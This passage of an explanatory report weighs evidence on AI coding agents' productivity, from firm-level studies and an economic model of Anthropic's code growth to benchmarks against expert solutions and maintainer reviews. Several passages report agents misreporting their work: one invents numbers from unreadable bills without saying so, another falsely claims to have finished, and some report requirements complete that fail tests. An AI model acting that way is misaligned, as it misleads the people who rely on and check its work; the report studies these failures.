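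Self-reports nevertheless dominate the research. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of Claude Code and a similar tool, cites a review that found satisfaction surveys to be the most common way to measure productivity. It also notes that some randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, though a single study typically uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple conclusion that holds in every context.

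### Better models against older ones

METR's newest randomised experiment no longer has a group without AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

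A fixed job keeps participants from holding back work they would hate to do by hand, and nobody has to give up AI. However, the experiment measures the gain from one model to the next but not the gain over working without AI. It also covers a single job scored by running time, much like Anthropic's hiring test, and agents are strongest at this kind of work.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no such gain from newer models in ordinary work on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The study followed 297 of these users before, during and after the ban and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

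With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher than during the ban, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The users each opened roughly five pull requests a day before, during and after the ban. Hua also examined upgrades to new versions of Claude's Opus and Sonnet models in 2026. Developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

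Hua's title claims more than this evidence supports. Developers who switched were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a better model could hardly raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. Counting merges also ignores how hard the changes were and how long they took. If the model lets a developer finish the usual five changes by lunchtime and then stop work, it has saved a lot of time, but the count is still five.

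### More code, hardly more software

Employers care more about what the whole company releases than about an individual developer's time. Chen and Stratton studied this with records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, such as code changes, finished tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

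No one assigned the agents at random, so *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted them at different times, a design called staggered difference-in-differences. For example, one hotel group might start using agents in May and another in November. If pull requests rise by 30% between spring and summer at the first group and by 7% at the second, the method, roughly speaking, treats the 7% as the rise that would have happened anyway and attributes the remaining 23 points to the agents. The study combines many such comparisons across hundreds of firms.

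The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed the same path without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing comes from security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, though a firm about to expand might also speed up legal approval.

They estimated the effects of the older code-suggesting assistants separately from those of agents:

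| Outcome | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; above 12% ruled out |

The data on finished tasks come from Jira, a program in which teams record their work and close a task once the code is in use. The agents' effect on finished work could be anywhere from zero to 12%, and a 12% gain would be valuable to a firm. But the gain in code was clearly larger than the gain in released software. Bigger tasks would have hidden some of the progress, so the researchers predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had grown. They also found no significant effect on employment.

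Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall with agents to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Longer reviews can offset much of the gain from faster writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hotel group's engineers spend six hours writing each change and two hours reviewing a colleague's. Agents cut the writing to four hours but raise the review to three. Writing is now 50% faster, but a finished change takes seven hours of work instead of eight, so the team completes only 14% more changes.

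Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that large gains in coding shrink before the software reaches users. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, more AI work adds little unless people's work grows with it. In four large app stores, they found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total use.

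Firms can decide how much human review to require, however. Hua's developers mostly merged their own work without anyone else reading it. In July 2026, Sanfilippo still reviewed AI-written code for Redis, but he had come to think this was mostly pointless. Eastwood reports in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to ease such bottlenecks. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so they can't show whether this has started to happen.

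### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from this that agents had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

His simplest version uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code q and the amount of everything else r, such as thinking, planning and writing:

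Y = q^β × r^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. He assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so r stays the same. If q grows eightfold, Y grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The obvious objection is that research may need code and ideas in nearly fixed proportions, in which case much more code should help very little. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution between code and other work can vary. For each elasticity, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to end up producing eight times as much code.

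| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain barely changes. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if coding became extremely fast. That frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The near-perfect balance is a coincidence of the number eight. Close to an elasticity of 1, the effect of changing the elasticity is proportional to

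−ln M + (ln M)² / 2

where M is the growth in code. This is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up important code less than unimportant code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The calculation depends on the eightfold figure measuring useful code, and Kwa lists several ways it might not. One is that AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers who worked under both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was available, although the trial's participants were slower with it on average. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as wordy as the old, which is Kwa's rough middle value, useful code has grown to 4.4 times the old level and the gain in research output is about twofold. He doubts that wordiness explains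 much more than that, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person has since risen to eight times that level.

People may also write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand because it is barely useful. Someone at METR, for example, had a program made to draw the connections between all the tasks in a project. Kwa's model partly accounts for this by giving extra code less and less value, but it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If coding with an agent has become more fun, as it was for Denicola, they may do too much of it. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below two.

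Most of the apparent conflict between his estimate and the study of 718 firms is over how much the amount of code grew. Using Chen and Stratton's 30% in Kwa's first formula gives a 14% rise in total output, barely above the 12% that they rule out. If coding takes 40% of working time instead of half, the rise is 11%, which they don't rule out. Chen and Stratton also had firms without agents for comparison, whereas Anthropic compared its staff with their own past, over years in which the company and its projects changed enormously.

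Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which isn't quite the same as Kwa's elasticity between code and other research. But if 0.25 applied to Anthropic's researchers, Kwa's formulas would imply that coding had become about 270 times faster and that researchers now spend 1.5% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. Either bottlenecks constrain AI research less than commercial software, or much of Anthropic's extra code adds little.

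Anthropic's estimate is lower than Kwa's. In April 2026, it wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both estimates can be right, because AI progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa quotes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up in research is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. By that formula, if researchers work 2.83 times as fast, research as a whole moves 1.77 times as fast.

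OpenAI's engineers show a similar rise in output. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is only two days out of 101. The estimates are also rough, since for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

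METR has since examined the question inside Anthropic, with access to confidential evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

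## Agents against expert solutions on many tasks

Inside a company, people and agents produce the work together, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by having an agent do a task alone and comparing its result with an expert's. Repeating this on dozens of tasks also lets them estimate how often agents win, which no single contest or large build can show. In most recent tests, however, researchers compared the agents' work with programs that people had finished earlier, under different conditions and often for a different purpose.

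### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks and the same amount of time. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had eight.

The tasks had different units, so METR put every result on one scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

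The starting result comes from a program given to everyone, and the reference result comes from a strong solution prepared beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting program trains a model in 100 minutes and the reference solution takes 40. Cutting the time to 55 minutes covers 45 of the 60 minutes between them and scores 0.75. Leaving the program unchanged scores 0, and beating the reference time scores more than 1.

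Most of the agents' attempts achieved nothing, but a few were excellent, so METR also looked at what an agent could do by splitting its time into several short runs and keeping the best (best-of-k scoring). An agent could measure its own score during the task, so it could pick the best run itself. Suppose each half-hour run has a one in ten chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 0.1. Four runs fit into two hours, and the best of them scores 0.34 on average. Sixteen fit into eight hours, and the best scores 0.81 on average.

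Experts probably lead at eight hours partly because they keep building on their earlier work, while an agent that restarts in this way benefits from extra time only by getting more chances to be lucky. In Anthropic's hiring test, Opus 4.5 was similarly ahead at two hours but behind the people who took as long as they liked.

Newer models do much better on this kind of work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build AI systems, for example by training a model from scratch or writing a harness. On the training task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.77 against the human baseline's 14.17 (lower is better), partly because it used about half as much compute. Its harness also scored higher than Claude Code, but only because it fixed one more bug, which is worth a fifteenth of the total score.

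The harness results also depended on which model the researchers ran inside each one. A harness written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 with one Chinese model and 0.072 with another. The second score was low mainly because the harness accepted that model's false claims to have finished. A harness written by a DeepSeek model scored 0.094 with the first model and 0.366 with the second. A test with only one of these models would have shown a clear winner, but which harness won would have depended on the model chosen.

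### Forty-eight freelancers and four agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agents with people on 16 ordinary office tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, mouse movements and typing. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

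Agents were much faster and cheaper, and their work was worse:

| | Agents compared with the freelancers |
|---|---|
| Time, on tasks that both completed | 88.3% less |
| Cost per task | $0.94 or $2.39 for OpenHands, against $24.79 |
| Success rate | 32.5 to 49.5% lower |

At that speed, a job that takes a person two hours takes an agent about 14 minutes. Agents also took up to 96.6% fewer actions, which the paper's introduction describes as being up to 96.6% faster. The number of actions doesn't measure speed, because an agent might create a whole file in one action, while a person might only type a short phrase.

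The cost figures leave out the work of checking the result, which is expensive when failures are hard to see. One task was to copy data from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. The more expensive version of OpenHands saves $22.40 per task. An employee paid $50 an hour would use up that saving in 27 minutes of checking, even if the agent's work was correct.

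Four of the tasks were in engineering. The workers had to report how much of a program its tests covered, get the JanusGraph database running, repair a faulty development set-up and update a document for developers. None of these involves designing a program of any size, so they are weak evidence about open-ended engineering. The speed and cost figures cover all 16 tasks together. The agents worked most like the freelancers on engineering, though, where 90% of their steps matched, compared with 72% on design. OpenHands, which is designed for coding, got further through the engineering tasks than ChatGPT Agent and Manus did with models from the same families.

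The design tasks show a difference in quality that an automatic check could easily miss. When asked for a company web page, two of the three freelancers made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while all four agents made pages that suited only a laptop. The instructions didn't require this, but a client would probably have expected a page that worked on all three.

The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI. Those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, and those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower. The workers were not randomly assigned to these methods, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less skilled ones were more likely to hand over everything.

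These results date from 2025. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, and agents have since become far more capable. The study is most useful for its method, because people and agents received the same instructions and the researchers could see how each side worked.

### Rebuilding what a paper contributed

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) sets agents a harder kind of problem. The researchers took the published code behind computer science papers, deleted the part that implements each paper's main idea, and asked agents to write a replacement that beats the original. The 48 tasks range from databases and cryptography to robotics. Of these, 47 come from 44 papers, and the other is an original code-breaking challenge.

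One task concerns software that generates video. These programs spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates every part of the video to every other part. The SVG-EAR paper speeds this up by calculating part of it exactly and estimating the rest. To make the task, researchers deleted the functions that do this but left the rest of the program, which still calls them. An agent may edit only the files that held the deleted code. To pass, it must cut the running time to at most 96% of the authors' time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits of the authors' results.

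Each agent has five hours. It can submit versions for scoring up to 100 times on many tasks, but only three times on some of the expensive ones. At the end it must choose one version, which the researchers test on hidden cases. They leave this choice to the agent, instead of picking the best version themselves as in best-of-k scoring, because they consider choosing part of a researcher's job. An agent passes only if it meets the threshold on every measure in every hidden test.

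Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Each of the other eleven agents passed fewer than half. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks, and each of the other 32 was passed by at least one agent. The agents tried each task once, so by the Clopper–Pearson method Opus 5.5's result is compatible with a success rate from 43% to 72% on tasks of this kind.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much a single result can be trusted. In simplified form, the chance that an agent beats the authors on one measure is

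P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + u − d)))

Here a is the agent's general strength, d is the difficulty and u is how far this run lands above or below the agent's usual level. Mang and colleagues estimated from all the results that u has a standard deviation of about 2. When an agent's strength matches the difficulty, its chance is 50% on a typical run, 88% on a run one standard deviation above and 12% on a run one standard deviation below. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so u mixes luck with the agent's particular talent for that task, and separating the two would take repeated runs.

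The leading agent also changed with the budget per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, did best at the smallest budgets, though this depends on how the researchers priced its tokens. Opus 5.5 did best at the largest budgets.

### Three of the tasks up close

The pass mark doesn't show how much the agents' results varied. The most inventive solution the researchers describe came from Muse Wonder 1.0, on a task about QuarterPIR, which lets someone read one database entry without the server learning which one. In the authors' version, every reply contains one extra value for each group of entries. The reader needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal their previous lookup. Muse Wonder replaced the whole set of values with two checksums, a method that some disk arrays use to recover data after two disks fail. This made the replies much shorter without any loss of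 privacy.

Most agents passed this task, but no other passing solution saved nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. The researchers noticed the idea only when they read the code.

A network switch has to decide which waiting packet to send next, and BBQ is a circuit design that makes this decision very quickly. In a task based on BBQ, Opus 5.5 got the highest score and produced the fastest circuit for the largest case tested. But its circuit was also the largest of those that passed, and it can't handle queues as large as those BBQ was designed for. The score ignored circuit size, so Opus 5.5 beat BBQ only on the part of the problem that the test measured. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also passed, with a circuit about the size of BBQ's that handled more operations per second at every size tested. Its circuit scored lower but is a more convincing improvement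 on BBQ.

The rules can also be harsh on agents. No agent passed the video task, but GPT-6 Astra came close. Its version was faster than the authors' on every hidden clip, and its videos were on average closer to the full calculation's output. It failed because image quality fell short on two clips. Someone generating videos might well have preferred it to the authors' version. Across the whole test, most runs that scored higher overall than the authors' code failed on at least one measure.

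### Why the first FrontierCS looked so different

The first FrontierCS, published in December 2025, found models far behind human experts. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that agents overtook the experts in ten months. In the first, a model received only a description of a problem and wrote one program, which the researchers scored afterwards. In the second, an agent gets a working code base with one part missing and learns its score as it works.

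The opponents changed as well. Mang and colleagues write that on the first FrontierCS, on *ALE-Bench* and in AtCoder's heuristic contests, agents "stay below the top human experts". That was already out of date for AtCoder, where OpenAI's system had won the World Tour Finals three months earlier. On the first test, agents had to match people who are exceptionally good at this kind of problem, while on the second they have to beat the code that a research group happened to release. Better models surely explain much of the change in results, and running Opus 5.5 on the first test under the old rules would show how much.

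### Eighty-six out of a hundred

The most lopsided result comes from a test of scientific programming that EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported on 1 December. Each of its 100 tasks starts with a working program, which the agent has up to 12 hours to edit or replace using practice data. The agent's program is then scored on hidden tests, and the agent wins if it scores higher than an expert's solution.

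| Model | Wins over the expert solution, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Opus 5.5 won 86 tasks, 72 of them by more than five points. By the Clopper–Pearson method, 86 wins are compatible with a win rate of about 78% to 92%. Each model tried each task only once, so Opus 5.5's five-win lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is too small to show that it is better. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is large enough to take seriously.

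The wins are harder to interpret as a comparison with people, because EconoTimes doesn't name the benchmark or report who wrote the expert solutions, how long they worked or whether they knew how the test would score them. Beating an expert who spent an afternoon on a task is very different from beating one who spent a year, but the count of 86 would be the same in either case.

A smaller test, STEMBench, comes with more detail about its expert solutions. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on twelve problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Every problem has two reference scores, one from a submission that uses no knowledge of the field and one from the researchers' own reproduction of a published method. On a task about identifying a type of particle jet, for instance,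 these are 0.063 and 0.884. The difference shows how much specialist knowledge helps, and it is much smaller on some problems.

At least one model's average score beat the expert reference on seven of the twelve problems. That is weaker evidence than a single model winning on all seven, because a win by any of the eight models counts. The models lost on problems that involve estimating uncertainty, inferring hidden quantities or causes, or classifying patients from hospitals that were not in the training data. On such problems, a program can look right on the available data and still be wrong, so an agent gets less feedback.

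Avanesyan and colleagues describe the expert score as a reference point, not an upper limit. They explain that whoever reproduced the published method did so without looking at the scoring program, to avoid fitting the reference to the score. The human side was therefore not trying to maximise the number that decides the winner in a comparison with agents.

Older agents already had an advantage over expert solutions of this kind. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran four of them on 20 scientific machine-learning problems, starting from the researchers' reproduction of the best published results. The agents' average improvement ranged from 4.4% (GPT-5.4) to 10.4% (Claude Opus 4.6). Two problems, with gains of 64.4% and 46.4%, account for much of Opus 4.6's average, which would be about 5% without them. Gains that vary this much between problems may depend as much on how well people had already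 optimised each one as on the agent.

### Whether a finished solution is a fair opponent

The tests differ most in where the human result came from.

| Test | Human side | Conditions for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | Experts attempting the same tasks | The same time budget |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Three freelancers per task, with any tools | The same instructions |
| FrontierCS 2, 2026 | Code released with a paper | Five hours, with scores along the way |
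| 100 scientific tasks, 2026 | An expert solution per task | A working program and up to 12 hours |
| STEMBench, 2026 | A reproduction of a published method | Practice data, and on eight tasks a collection of papers |

People worked on the task as the test defined it only in the first two. In the others, only the agent had a target to beat. Researchers write code for a paper to show that an idea works. Once the results support that, they have little reason to spend another month making the program 5% faster, and they may prefer code that other people can read. An agent that knows exactly which numbers are scored can spend all its time improving them, as Opus 5.5 did when it made the BBQ circuit larger.

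This objection is strong for some tasks in FrontierCS 2 and weak for others. One task comes from a 2008 paper on generating tests automatically, whose authors can't have expected anyone to race against their program 18 years later. But several of the papers are about speed. One of them presents Edlib, a library for comparing genetic sequences, as fast. Another reference program, RUNLTS, came from the 2025 edition of a championship in which entrants try to predict what a processor will have to do next. Its authors wrote it to win, so it is much closer to a contest opponent. Separate pass rates for the two kinds of paper would show whether agents mainly beat people who weren't competing.

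Published code may also be easy to improve for reasons that have little to do with skill. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, agents improved EAX, a sophisticated program for finding the shortest route through a list of cities, but the researchers found that adjusting one of the program's settings gave at least as large a gain. An expert given an hour to adjust the settings before the comparison would have erased the agents' lead. The large wins over finished code can't be properly understood unless somebody also spends a fixed time tuning the human solution for the test.

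The same study shows how much agents rely on what people have already built. Agents writing a solver from scratch beat the human programs on a fairly simple factory-scheduling problem, but remained far behind mature expert-written programs on the route problem and two industrial problems from the ROADEF contests. FrontierCS 2 and the 100 scientific tasks both begin with working code. In FrontierCS 2, the remaining code shows the agent which functions are missing and what the rest of the program requires of them. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide how to divide up the problem, which is a large part of engineering.

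The agents may also have learned the solutions in training, because the papers were public. Mang and colleagues blocked internet access only during the task, so that no agent could download the original code. Remembering the code would not be enough, since a copy of the SVG-EAR functions would run at about the original speed and fail the requirement to be 4% faster. But an agent that remembered it could start from an idea that took the authors months to find and spend its five hours improving it.

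Some of the differences favour the humans. The authors could work for as long as they liked, whereas the agents had five hours and, on some tasks, only three scored attempts. The agents also had to win on every measure at once, including on cases they had never seen, while the authors' code was the standard they were judged against. Given these constraints, 28 passes out of 48 is impressive, and few engineers new to these programs could probably match it in an afternoon.

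Nobody has tested that belief on these tasks. As RE-Bench did, the researchers could give engineers the same damaged code base, five hours and scores that the agents get, on at least a random ten of the 48 tasks. This would show whether agents beat people under equal conditions. Letting the original authors return for five hours would be a harder test for the agents, since those authors know the problem best and would now have a target too.

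For a company that wants to improve an old program, finished code is still the right baseline for judging an agent, as the old version of Bun was for Sumner, provided the test measures everything the company cares about, such as circuit size.

These results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's more modest judgement of the same model. Anthropic's engineers also have to decide which program is worth improving and what counts as better, and the tests had settled both before any agent started. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, spent ten working days testing the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model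 quickly. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own, though it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

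## Whether agents' work is accepted and lasts

The tests against expert solutions measure only whether an agent's program reaches a set mark. In a working software project, somebody also has to accept the change, and other people then have to build on it. Passing hidden tests shows that a program behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover, but shows little about whether the change is fit to keep.

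Suppose a hotel's booking system overcharges guests who book a week and leave after five nights. An agent's repair passes a hidden test that enters one such booking on the website and checks the bill. But the receptionists use a different screen with the same mistake, which the agent didn't fix. The agent also wrote a new price calculation although the system already had one. An engineer who knows the system would probably send the repair back. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that programmers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works.

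### Four maintainers and 296 patches

SWE-bench Verified gives agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their patches, which are small changes to existing code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR researchers recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into these projects, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. Two maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025.

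The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally do, accepting each one or asking for changes, and gave a reason for each refusal. Nobody told them which patches came from people. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any. This made the review more lenient toward the agents' patches.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, mixed in with the AI patches. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches (32 of 47). METR therefore divides every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

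Maintainers refused some patches over style or a project's conventions. They refused others for more serious reasons, because the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, although it had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The time horizon also depends heavily on who judges the patches. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates about 50 minutes with the automatic grader and about 8 minutes with the maintainers.

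The Decoder's headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* is accurate, but readers could easily take it as a comparison with people. The maintainers who reviewed the AI code also rejected about a third of the human patches, which their own projects had already accepted. They rated most of these rejected patches as nearly ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. The human baseline is also uncertain because it includes only 47 patches. Maintainers accepted 32 of them, which by the Clopper–Pearson method is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 53% to 81%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore score anywhere from 42% to 64% relative to that baseline, and the study's published intervals leave out this uncertainty.

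The human patches were also finished versions that had been through the projects' own process, while each agent submitted one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. A human contributor's first draft might have done worse than 68%. METR explicitly declines to call the study a comparison of AI and people under equal conditions, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The patches were also small, with the human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. The audit is strongest as evidence that, in 2025, passing this test overstated how much of an agent's work a project could use.

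### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance because asking them to read every patch is slow. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present the result as a test of whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and the maintainer's checklist together cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

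An agent that fails any of the checklist's blocking items gets zero for the task. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the items it meets. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October version has 43% more blocking items, and its model solutions change 67% more files. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning things an agent should work out without being told. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, like the hotel's second booking screen.

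The stricter version separated models that had looked similar:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost since version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its own comparison. This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes, because the score also depends on how many points the model earns on tasks where it clears the blocking items. An agent that clears those items on six tasks in ten and earns 82% of the points on those six scores about 49%. An agent that clears them on only five but earns nearly all the points on those scores about the same, although it produces acceptable work less often.

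Cognition chose the tasks, checklists and weights, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It introduces the test by arguing, from its experience with Devin, that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", a view that suits a company selling tools for supervising and directing models. But other companies' models lead the table, and the maintainers who wrote the tasks have their own reputations to protect. A bigger problem is that the test only ranks models against one another.

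The standard may also be higher than the one human programmers meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project actually merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found subtle faults in the merged version. During one of these checks, an agent discovered a security hole in a project's code. Some of the merged human changes would therefore probably lose points on the checklists for their own tasks. Grading them would take little work, since the code already exists, and would provide a human score to compare with the 49.1%.

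### A new employee among 26 simulated colleagues

An agent taking FrontierCode can work out the unstated requirements from the prompt and the code. In a company, some of these requirements are known only to other people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 development assignments, each in a different real code base, in which an agent works at a simulated firm with 26 colleagues. Each colleague has a job and knows only some of the facts. The agent has to find out what to build, settle contradictions, write the code and check it.

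Cornelißen (2026) gives more details of the test's set-up in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, an article for the German site KIberblick. The firm behind the test is TokenWave AI of Palo Alto. An agent starts with a briefing of a little over 200 words and has access to a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes. The decisive requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues.

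The hidden tests include some that fail on the old code and should pass once the work is done. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 63% of these, yet they completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments. The two figures are less contradictory than they look. If an assignment had six separate requirements and an agent met each with a probability of 63%, it would meet all six with a probability of

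0.63^6 ≈ 0.06

so a 6% completion rate is about what an agent with that many loose ends would get.

However, this simple calculation fails when the agents get more help. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 points. At a 79% pass rate, the formula predicts that Astra would complete about 24% of assignments, but the number of completed assignments did not change. Asking the wrong questions was therefore not the only obstacle. Most assignments seem to contain something the agents get wrong even when told exactly what to do.

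On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible. It still obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, because agents often failed to follow up when someone put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed the tests. For a manager, this may be worse than the low completion rate, because somebody has to check everything the agent hands over.

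Xuan's abstract reports results for eleven models but mentions no human attempts at the assignments. The test counts an assignment as failed if any requirement is missing at handover. A newly hired engineer with a 200-word briefing would also miss requirements, but in a real firm a colleague would notice and the engineer would finish the job the following week. The test is good evidence that agents don't yet deliver such work complete on their own, but it can't show what share of the assignments people would have completed.

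A similar test of office work suggests that the problem is not permanent. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues, a company handbook and new events arriving through the day. An agent fails the day if it misses any required duty or does anything forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%. The tasks involve no large code base, so the 69.6% can't be compared directly with the 8%. But it shows that at least one agent can keep track of a day's obligations to other people, and failure to do so was much of what went wrong in the simulated software firm.

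### Agents' changes in public projects

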